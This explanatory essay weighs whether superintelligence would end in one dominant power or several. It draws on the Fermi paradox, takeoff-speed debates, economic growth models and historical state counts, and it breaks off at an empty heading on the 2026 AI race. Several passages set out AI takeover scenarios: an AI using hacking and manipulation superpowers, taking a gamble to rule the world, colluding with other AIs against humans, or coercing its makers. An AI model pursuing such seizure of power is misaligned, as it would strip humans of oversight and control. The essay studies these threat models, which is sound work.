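# One dominant superintelligence or many: what the age of the universe and the absence of alien interference suggest

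## The question, its terms and the three conclusions drawn from silence

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Writers who take its arrival seriously disagree about who would hold power afterwards. Some expect a single dominant power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a *singleton*. Others expect several lasting powers that keep one another in check. Most of this dispute concerns technology and strategy on Earth, but part of it draws on astronomy. The universe is old, and other civilisations may have built superintelligence long ago, but no outside power has visibly stopped humans from building their own. People have drawn incompatible conclusions from this lack of visible interference, partly because they mean different things by "one power".

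### One power or several

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", social skills and general wisdom included. The hardware is irrelevant: a single computer would qualify, and so would a network of them or a mass of cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they do things that no individual can. They are not intellects, and at many tasks they are much worse than one person. (Nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community.)

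The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005) used it in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

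This is a very broad definition. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It doesn't require a ruler. If all advanced cultures converged on the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as the one agency. So would a moral code whose followers favoured one another, once it had enough followers that holdouts did better by joining and someone could enforce compliance. A singleton can contain a huge variety of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. If it is a machine, it might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that those living under it hardly noticed. On Bostrom's account, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space.

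Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This claim is easier to accept because the definition is broad enough to include a shared ethic as well as a machine dictator. But that breadth also makes it harder to infer how a singleton would behave. For example, converged values might or might not include a wish to suppress newcomers.

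Writers have treated the opposite term, "multipolar", less carefully. In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom wrote that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might be abrupt and singular or "more gradual and multi-polar". Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition fits today's world, but it would also fit a world one week before a takeover. A question about how things end needs a stricter definition, in which a multipolar outcome is a lasting state with two or more independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest. Even this definition covers very different worlds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an oligopoly of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number of them. Game theory can model the oligopoly directly,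 while the diluted world requires tools from economics and evolutionary biology.

Bostrom's later book, also titled *Superintelligence*, describes how the world could go from many powers to one through a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and resources large enough for its holder to take complete control if it chooses. Whether a lead in AI could grow that large depends on how fast the leader improves and how its rivals respond. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) describes a slower route, through trade, that needs no seizure of power: as communication improves, separate AIs hand more and more of their thinking over to larger systems, until the whole network behaves much like the inside of a single mind. The same essay treats a singleton as an absorbing state, a condition that a system can enter but never leave. If so, the chance that one has formed grows with time,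 though the essay adds that this doesn't make a singleton inevitable or even likely. The model's starting assumption is wrong if singletons can fall apart.

### Earth, the galaxy and the universe

A singleton is always defined relative to a particular domain. Bostrom allowed that one universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. He also said that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Both remarks follow from the first of the two powers. A world government could not prevent every threat to its supremacy if a stronger neighbour could arrive and overrule it, but a civilisation whose ships and signals can never reach Earth is no threat.

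"One or many?" can therefore have different answers for Earth, for the galaxy and for the universe. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a case where the answers differ. Suppose one of several AIs on Earth grows strong enough to stop the others from launching self-replicating probes, but cannot or does not want to destroy them. If it kept up the ban for long enough (at least thousands of years, perhaps millions), it would own nearly everything that craft from Earth can reach, while its rivals survived on Earth.

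If a thousand planets each had one ruler, the galaxy would have a thousand. Whether one of them could absorb the rest depends partly on whether conditions in space are *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. For the universe as a whole, "many" is the natural answer if civilisations are spread through it, because the expansion of space permanently prevents some regions from contacting others.

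### The Fermi question

Over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues about extraterrestrials: "Where are they?" He never published the remark, but according to Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, his colleagues passed it on by word of mouth, and Michael Hart formally set out the argument and its mathematics in 1975. The *Fermi question*, or Fermi paradox, is why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe so old and large.

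The puzzle rests on three figures: the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. A craft travelling at 5 per cent of light speed would cross the galaxy in about 2 million years, and one at 2 per cent in about 5 million. Even if stops to build new ships made the crossing take ten times as long, it would still take only around one per cent of Earth's age or less. Scientific American says more generally that an advanced civilisation could have reached every part of the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) points out that Earth-like planets could have formed billions of years before ours, so other civilisations could have started long before we did.

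The signs we should expect to see depend on how civilisations grow. An *expanding* civilisation ("loud" or "grabby" in the literature) spreads at a large fraction of light speed, visibly changes the regions it takes and stops new civilisations from arising there. A *quiet* civilisation does not expand visibly and is hard to detect. Expanding civilisations also create a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some histories contain observers who can ask the question. If one had taken the Sun's neighbourhood before humans evolved, we would not exist to ask it.

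*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) presents the reasoning as a syllogism with three statements: extraterrestrials exist, they are here, and we observe them. If existence makes presence likely, and presence makes observation likely, then the lack of observation counts against existence. The first inference fails if exponential growth is unsustainable, as the paper proposes it may be, and other civilisations therefore grew slowly, or grew fast and collapsed, and never arrived. The second fails if messenger probes are sitting unnoticed in the asteroid belt. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) groups the answers similarly: intelligent life is rare or out of range, it expands too slowly, or it is already widespread but invisible to us. The last group includes the zoo hypothesis, in which others know about Earth and deliberately leave it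 alone.

### The argument from the absence of interference

The argument about superintelligence adds two things to Fermi's: a claim about what older civilisations turn into, and a claim about what they would then want. *Interference* means action by a non-human outside power that stops, slows or steers what happens on Earth, above all the building of advanced AI. A power is *within reach* if it is near enough and old enough that its signals or craft could have arrived by now. The bare argument then goes like this:

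1. Other civilisations arose within reach of Earth, some of them long before ours.
2. At least some of them built superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence tends to end in a singleton, so at least one dominant power now exists within reach.
4. A dominant power would not tolerate a possible rival, and would interfere before anyone on Earth built one.
5. Nobody has observed any interference.
6. So at least one of the first four statements is false, or interference has happened and escaped notice.

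Three rival conclusions are on offer:

- (a) Dominant superintelligences are rare or never form.
- (b) A restrained one already rules our region.
- (c) Nobody is within reach.

Anyone who concludes that dominant superintelligences are rare must reject either the tendency towards a singleton or the assumption that civilisations build superintelligence at all. Some people hold this view without relying on astronomy. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues from theory that no singleton can be stable. It claims that minds and states stay unified only while they act together against outside resistance, so a power with no rivals left would split into factions and lose its original values in the fighting.

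If a ruler exists but holds back, step 4 is wrong about motives. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there is probably some entity, or set of entities, whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. This "cosmic host" could consist of galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation or a god. It might care what happens in a place and still not intervene. Bostrom compares it to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum to guarantee it, but refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. The host need not be nearby, and it need not be a singleton, since its members might be fully unified or might work at cross-purposes. Much of Bostrom's case rests on simulations, other universes and an infinite cosmos, and he considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains extraterrestrial civilisations.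 *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* deals more directly with our own region, suggesting that Earth may be a primitive subcivilisation inside a vast galactic one and completely unaware of it. If so, by Bostrom's definition, nothing built on Earth could be a singleton without first displacing or joining the power above it. Interference too subtle to notice also belongs under this heading, since a machine singleton could be very discreet.

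The argument fails at its first step if nobody is within reach. Bostrom's essay *Where Are They* reasons that life could have begun in billions and billions of places, yet we can observe no other civilisation. It infers a "Great Filter", one or more steps on the way to a visible civilisation that almost nothing gets through. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) treats the scientific uncertainties as probabilities and finds a substantial chance that we are alone.

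That paper also states that an explanation based on how civilisations behave works only if the behaviour is extremely reliable. If 99 per cent of a thousand civilisations destroyed themselves, ten would still survive. For restraint to explain the silence, there must be *uniformity of motive*, meaning that every power within reach must act alike, since one exception would break the silence. A region with a single ruler meets this requirement easily if the ruler can also restrain everyone beneath it, because only one motive matters.

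One further position fits none of the three conclusions neatly. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* reasons from the absence of visible aliens to dominant AI, the reverse of the claim that dominant AI is rare. The argument is that large-scale expansion into space requires enormous amounts of computation, and a civilisation with that much computation will build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board) before it expands very far. Biological populations would be unlikely to restrain themselves for long, so something must hold them back. An AI strong enough to exterminate, persuade or coerce its makers could do it, most likely by coercion. A reply to the essay objects that we see no traces of large AI-run civilisations either, so the dominant AIs must also have chosen to stay small. On this picture, many planets each have a singleton, but none of them rules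 the galaxy. Dominant superintelligences are then neither rare nor reduced to a single ruler over our region, an outcome that is hard to describe without separating the planetary scale from the galactic one.

All these positions involve two separate questions. The first is what other civilisations, if there were any, developed into, and the second is what AI development on Earth will lead to. Bostrom's hypothesis concerned only life that originates on Earth. Christian extended the question to intelligent life in general in *Is the unipolar future of a "singleton" the inevitable destiny*, a one-line contribution to the website Edge.

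People who infer our future from the fate of other civilisations usually assume, following Copernicus, that Earth is typical. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) argues that if Earth is about average for its age, then biospheres older than ours show, on average, what ours will become. The paper adds that this is why some people who study humanity's future, including Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, have hoped that intelligent beings evolved nowhere else in the galaxy. If others did evolve, whatever silenced them might also happen to us. But if Earth is alone, no older civilisation's history can serve as a forecast, and we have to settle the question of one power or several from what we know about AI and about Earth.

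## How a lead in AI could end in one power, or fail to

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four steps from many AI projects to a singleton. AI becomes good at improving AI, the leading project pulls further ahead of the others, its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, and whoever holds that advantage chooses to use it. If any of these steps fails, several powers may survive.

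### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The process starts with a "seed AI", a system that can help improve itself. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, people do most of the improving at first, but eventually the system does most of it. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and the system's abilities may rise very fast in an "intelligence explosion". It might then have "superpowers" in some or all of six fields: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom defines these relative to the rest of the world, so a system has a hacking superpower only if it substantially outdoes everyone else on Earth combined. An AI far better than any human hacker would not have this superpower if its rivals ran comparable systems.

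Whether the leader gets that far ahead depends largely on the speed of the *takeoff*, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the historical races that Bostrom considered, in which the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts decades, a lead of that size matters very little. If it lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. In a takeoff of intermediate length, the second project may start before the first finishes but still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence, because progress speeds up towards the end. Other things matter too, such as how easily ideas leak and whether a government seizes the winner's gains.

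Even a very capable AI might not give anyone a decisive advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity while different owners used them for different ends, as usually happens with a new technology. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before it had no such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer's relation to us might be like an elephant's to a mouse.

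Finally, the leader must choose whether to use such an advantage to form a singleton, and Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely to do so than a human group. One reason is that an AI might be more willing to take risks. A member of Grace's reading group gave the example of a government facing a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world and a 50 per cent chance of destruction. The government would probably decline, but an AI that cared only about the expected amount of resources might accept.

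### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve along the same exponential curve and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(6/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

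The formula doesn't include the date, so with a fixed doubling time of one year, a leader who is six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as the follower today and will still be 1.4 times as capable in twenty years. For the ratio to grow while the lead stays at six months, growth has to speed up. If doubling times shrink from a year to three months and then to one month, the ratio rises from 1.4 to about 64. When growth slows because the easy improvements have run out, the follower closes most of the gap without ever having grown faster than the leader did.

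Growth whose rate keeps rising is called *superexponential*. Its simplest form is Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*), where Y₀ is the starting size and *k* is a constant, and the growth rate at any moment is proportional to the size already reached. Let one economy start at 2 and another at 1, with *k* = 0.05 per year. After five years they stand at 4 and 1.33, a ratio of 3. After nine years they stand at 20 and 1.82, a ratio of 11, and after 9.9 years the ratio is 101. The smaller economy is exactly ten years behind the larger one on the same curve the whole time. (The formula sends the larger economy to infinity in year ten, which is impossible, so it can only describe the period before physical limits set in.)

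A large lead over the nearest rival might not be enough to beat everyone else combined. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's page, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. After a 1,000-fold jump it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another member of the group objected that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy, because it could defeat only the armies or steal faster than others produce. Christiano answered that this works only if the AI is better at theft than everyone else is, and thought it much likelier that states would confiscate a dominant firm's assets. The exception he took most seriously was a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research went overnight from a minor activity to the most important one,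 a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming.

### The debate of 2008

The disagreement about speed goes back to 2008, when Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI safety, on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local takeoff, in which a single AI might go from unimpressive to far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across a whole trading economy, with nobody able to keep the gains to themselves.

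Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own code would be the first system to improve its own ability to make improvements. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals but hardly changed as a process, and human brains produced science and industry but stayed the same themselves. An AI too weak to make useful changes to itself would improve little. Past some threshold, each change would make the next one easier, and improvement would keep accelerating.

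Hanson thought this put too much weight on one kind of innovation. The last three great accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) seemed similar in size, and in Hanson's view industry came from networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support. An AI free to rewrite itself may still lack the wisdom to do it well. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's picture to the path from gears to steam engines to railways, where each invention gave various people a starting point for the next. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with resources tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference.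 His post *How Different AGI Software* adds that a general AI needs competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. It would be hard for one team to build alone because it needs the breadth of a nation rather than a firm.

Yudkowsky gave the sharpest example in the debate. Several states are racing to run emulations of human researchers on very fast computers, and one succeeds a day before the others. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulated researchers do about a year's work in an hour. If they use that work to raise their speed tenfold, they do about ten years' work in the next hour. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, and conceded that the first emulations would confer no special advantage if they arrived while computers were still slow. He meant the example to show that races become less stable once a project contains its own research staff and supply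 chain. In today's chip industry, somebody has to build a new factory before a 50 per cent improvement in the laboratory can be put to use, and rivals hear about it in the meantime.

Yudkowsky then described three possible technological landscapes. In a smooth one, nobody can win outright, even if everyone hoards their discoveries. In a steeper one, a hoarder can pull ahead through compound growth, though sharing would prevent this. In one with cliffs, even if everyone shares everything up to some date, the next discovery will still give one of them the option of taking over. He placed nanotechnology in the second landscape and AI in the third. Hanson replied that people can talk themselves into a winner-take-all contest over any big technology, since anyone who expects such a contest will stop trading and start hoarding. He thought Yudkowsky would need a very good further argument to show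 that AI was different from every earlier technology, and he hadn't yet seen one.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the two men's incidental predictions about fifteen years after their debate. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulations, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had found promising. But Yudkowsky had also expected AI projects to differ so much in design that improvements to one would not carry over to another, and clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power. Developers instead converged on neural networks, mostly of a single type, and progress followed the growth of computing power. The review gives Hanson a slight win overall. I would put more weight on whether improvements carry over between projects than on the rest of the score, since a local takeoff depends on improvements staying within one project.

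None of the scored predictions covers the period after AI takes over its own research, which is where the two men disagreed most.

### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

An AI leader might reach a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). National economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. AI that could do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would become superexponential and the biggest economy would pull away, as in the worked example. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect such a large acceleration.

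Because other countries can trade with each other, a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. Davidson thinks whoever leads in AI could plausibly pass half, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent, which is roughly the share it would have if its output grew eightfold while everyone else's stood still. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

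Members of a winning bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it can only be captured in space. A country that held 90 per cent of the world economy might eventually lose its lead, once it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. But if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources first, catching up on technology would no longer help those countries much.

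A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machinery, against roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the machinery can build more of itself and doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in nine months. But Davidson estimates that just after human-level AI, doubling would take about a year, which is far too slow. He later decided that the count should start after AI's burst of self-improvement, when it could design much better machines. This improves the company's chances, though he would still bet against it.

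### What could hold a leader back

Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to the growth argument. The leader has to discover each technology, while its followers can buy the product and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers the leader's AI gives. To block this, the state would have to make a huge effort against the interests of its own companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms would earn most by selling their services abroad. For example, German workers following an American AI's instructions would build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there.

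A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, answered that people copy at human speed. If the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product is obsolete before anyone else has worked out how to make it. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that if AI speeds up inventing a hundredfold, it should speed up copying about as much. They traced the disagreement to whether other countries would have comparable AI in time. Davidson conceded that followers six months behind might well be too slow during the burst itself. Afterwards they would catch up on software, and the outcome would depend on how many years of industrial growth remained. Copying therefore protects the followers only if their own AI is nearly as good, or if growth slows before the outcome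 is settled.

Specialisation works in a similar way. No country makes everything that advanced chips require, and some steps depend on one supplier. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse poor terms from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. His critic thought that a superintelligence would get round this by hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or outbidding it for its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such firms keep their secrets on isolated machines and in people's heads, and he expected replacing ASML to take many months even with its suppliers' help. But if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, ASML would have no runner-up to wait for. Davidson called this probably the critic's strongest argument.

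Nuclear weapons protect even a state that has fallen far behind. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an exchange that Davidson posted in the same discussion, pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its economy and population, but this is no longer true for a country that can still retaliate after a first strike. The reply was that an economic lead this large would bring a technological one, which might eventually let the leader find and disable the other side's weapons. Winter-Levy had co-written an article on how advanced AI might undermine deterrence, so the two sides differ mainly on how large a lead would be needed to do so.

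Deterrence is also less likely to stop a rival from taking the rest of the solar system than to prevent conquest. A nuclear power would have to threaten war over mines on the Moon or solar collectors in orbit. That threat is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate against invasion. Another commenter observed that once most of the leader's industry is in space, a nuclear attack on its home country matters much less.

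### One power by agreement

A singleton can also form by agreement, if powers of similar strength decide that staying separate is too harmful and hand their highest decisions to a common authority. That authority could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and a scramble for space that might use up shared resources. Bostrom adds that it could prevent one state or clique from using a breakthrough to take nearly everything, and could keep unchecked evolutionary competition from pushing a population towards a future its members would hate. He expects support for a singleton to grow if these problems become more pressing, and a catastrophic war could speed this up.

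Yudkowsky made a similar case in the 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*. If many powers can physically attack one another, they must all spend heavily on defence, and without common property rights they race to grab whatever is unclaimed. He mentioned that AIs might enforce a treaty by inspecting one another's source code, a tool human diplomats have never had. He also described a version that is bad for everyone else, in which several AIs with no concern for humans trade improvements, compromise among themselves and take off together. Humans then face what amounts to a single power, even though no AI ever had a decisive lead over the others.

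The main objection to a singleton is that if it goes wrong, the whole civilisation fails with it. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and more successful societies give reformers a model to copy. A singleton has no neighbours, so these remedies are unavailable. Bostrom adds that a world authority could be wasteful, and that trying to impose one by force on powerful opponents could be disastrous. A good singleton might reduce the main danger by deliberately preserving different societies within it.

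Powers deciding whether to sign would have to weigh these risks, which reasonable people weigh very differently. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post preferred contending powers, even with a great many casualties, because a tyrant would sooner or later capture any central control and nobody could ever undo it. Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt a well-designed AI. Another commenter argued from moral uncertainty that a singleton can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can recall a wave of self-replicating colonists. This argument favors a singleton only if its rulers would be willing to give up power.

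An agreement to share control is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will lead, because a power that expects to win outright has little reason to share and one that has already lost has little to bargain with. But that is also when a power has the most to gain from cheating. According to Grace's summary, outsiders can easily monitor very large AI projects but may fail to trace a small one that was secret from the start. Bostrom expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton form, and cryptography to hinder the more centralised kinds. A treaty between powers that can't inspect each other's laboratories might slow a race without producing a common authority.

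### Can one large power stay in one piece?

Palladium's essay objects that a power without rivals must eventually split. If it is hard to hold one enormous agent together, that difficulty would affect every civilisation, whereas nuclear deterrence and ASML's monopoly are particular to Earth. It would also apply to a singleton formed by treaty as much as to one formed by conquest.

The essay also argues that a singleton would need specialised bodies, each of which would acquire interests of its own, as armies, intelligence agencies and cities do now. Even if these bodies agreed on ultimate values, they would compete for space and resources. Some disagreements also cannot be settled by thought alone. To find out whether an industrial or a more ecological technology works better in the long run, a society may have to build both on a large scale, and each would then have supporters who want it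 to survive. The singleton's success would also change the world until its founding values no longer fit. The essay's example is liberty, which had a clearer meaning in eighteenth-century America than it has now.

The rest of the argument is mathematical. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spent years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its values while rewriting itself and provably cooperate with its own copies. According to the essay, they gave up after running into results by Gödel, Löb and others on what a formal system can prove about itself. But an agent can be reliable without a proof that it is. The theorems rule out certain proofs an agent might give about itself, but they don't show that copies of an AI in different data centres will fight each other.

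The evidence from human institutions is also weaker than it seems, because the people in them have their own ambitions and families. Bostrom listed AI's ability to solve such loyalty problems among the things that could widen a leader's advantage. Copies of one AI might all want the same state of the world and care about their own survival only as a means to it. Such copies would have no reason to fight over who gets the resources, though a serious enough disagreement about facts might still divide them. Whether AIs will have such goals depends on how people build them.

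Palladium's standard for a singleton is also stricter than Bostrom's definition. Under his definition, factions can quarrel as long as none can overthrow the agency at the top. If they fight over who controls that agency, its values may change many times while the world remains a singleton. The singleton ends only when a faction holds territory or weapons beyond the centre's control. The ruler also wouldn't have to find and destroy every small AI hidden in its domain. When someone in Grace's reading group raised this as an objection, another member replied that the ruler only has to keep the others below a certain level of power.

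Palladium's argument is therefore strongest against a singleton that pursues one fixed purpose forever. It is weaker against a central power whose aims drift, provided the centre can see and reach everything it rules. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technology might make such a power permanently stable. That is conceivable on a single planet, where a signal can reach the far side in a fraction of a second, but over interstellar distances the centre would learn of a revolt only years after it began.

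## What Earth's political history and the present AI race show

Bostrom expects a singleton partly because he extrapolates from a trend in political history. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and in the past century states added regional alliances and international bodies. He also notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Researchers can roughly test the claimed trend with historical atlases, which show how much land each state held. The AI race provides a much shorter record, which shows how far apart the leading developers were at the end of 2026.

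### Fewer and larger states

As far as anyone can tell, villages stayed independent until perhaps 5000 BC. Then, as the anthropologist Carneiro (1970) wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, they began to merge into larger units at an increasing pace, and the first state appeared around 4000 BC. He later estimated that the world had fewer than 200,000 independent political units around 9000 BC, and that the number grew with the population to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC before falling. For a long time, new villages must have been forming faster than the early states could absorb them.

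A simple count of states gives Monaco the same weight as Russia. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Taagepera (1997) instead used an *effective number* of states, which is the square of the total land area divided by the sum of the squares of each state's area. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land have an effective number of 3.0, the same as three states of equal size. If one state held all the land, the effective number would be 1.

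Before the first states formed, the effective number of polities may have been around a million. It fell to about 600 under the Persian Empire around 500 BC, to 30 under the Mongols, and to 9 in 1925, when Britain ruled 35 million of the 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. Better communications explain part of the decline. Relay stations helped Persian kings control distant governors, and the telegraph made it possible to hold much larger empires together. But between 500 BC and AD 1600, the number jumped back to nearly 1,000 whenever the big empires collapsed.

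Taagepera fitted the area figures with the curve *N* = 1300 × e^(−0.0019*t*), where *t* is the year AD. On this curve the effective number halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. All the historical values lie within a factor of ten of the curve, so it fits the trend over five thousand years reasonably well but gives a poor estimate for any particular century. A similar curve for population falls more slowly and reaches 1 around 4300.

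Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) repeated the exercise in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, and Taagepera's earlier paper lists projections by three other researchers. The projected dates span almost 3,000 years.

| Projection | What it extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Record of historical empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | About 2300 |
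| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Several measures combined | About 4600 |

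Naroll assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up, but it did 24 years later. Taagepera's dates have also changed. The population date moved 700 years later between the two publications, although the historical record had grown by less than 30 years.

Even taken at face value, these curves give little support for expecting a singleton soon. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would form before about 2600, even briefly. A world of two equal states might appear for a while by 2200, but doesn't become as likely as not until 3400. A singleton produced by superintelligence this century would break with the trend.

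### The break-up of empires since 1945

The number of states has risen since the Second World War. The colonial empires broke into dozens of new countries, the Soviet Union later broke up too, and by the mid-1990s the world had about 200 political entities. The effective number of states by area rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990 and 24 in 1995.

Despite this apparent reversal, Taagepera's formula gives an effective number of about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The British Empire had put the world far ahead of the long trend, and decolonisation brought it roughly back to the curve. Taagepera also saw little room for further fragmentation. If Quebec, Tibet, Kashmir, the Sikh region of India and all of Russia's non-Russian republics became independent, the effective number would still be below 30.

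The population figures are harder to reconcile with a trend towards one state. By population, the effective number of states was about 5 around AD 100 and has not fallen below that since. In 1995 it was 15, while the formula gives about 6. Part of the reason is that China's share of the world's population fell from 37 per cent in 1800 to 21 per cent in 1995, and such shifts can raise this measure without any border moving. Even so, the series shows no movement towards a single state after AD 100.

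Bostrom could reply that counting states misses the newest layer of organisation. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* accepts that small states have multiplied, but points out that each era's dominant power has been larger than the last (the Dutch, then the British, then the Americans) and that international organisations have appeared above the states. These organisations still fall well short of a singleton. The United Nations can't tax its members' citizens or overrule its strongest members.

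### Why one planet's trend is weak evidence

The five thousand years of data come from a single history, in which each empire inherited land, methods and often officials from earlier ones. The Americas, which were cut off from the rest of the world for many thousands of years, are the nearest thing to an independent repetition. States arose in Peru and Central America too, about 4,000 years later than in Egypt. This is decent evidence that human societies tend to move from villages to states. Nobody has ever seen a whole world go from several powers to one, which is the step that matters for a singleton.

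The last step, to a world state, may be different. Empires often set size records by taking nominal control of nearly empty land, such as the Central Asian steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now claimed almost all such land, so a new record-holder on Earth would have to conquer its neighbours or persuade them to join. A world state would also have no outside enemy to unite against, and according to Palladium's essay, a power without one is likely to split.

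The formula doesn't settle the matter either. It predicts that the effective number will eventually fall below 1, which is meaningless, so the formula must fail at some point. It could fail when the number is 3 as easily as when it is 1. Taagepera acknowledged that nobody had yet produced a model of what drives the trend, and that any extrapolation without one is highly speculative.

Large states haven't become more durable either. Taagepera found that the median large polity kept more than half its peak size for about 130 years, and that this figure hadn't changed in five millennia. This matters because a singleton is interesting mainly for its potential to last. Human history is even weaker evidence about other civilisations, whose members might cooperate much more or much less readily than humans do.

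### The AI race in December 2026

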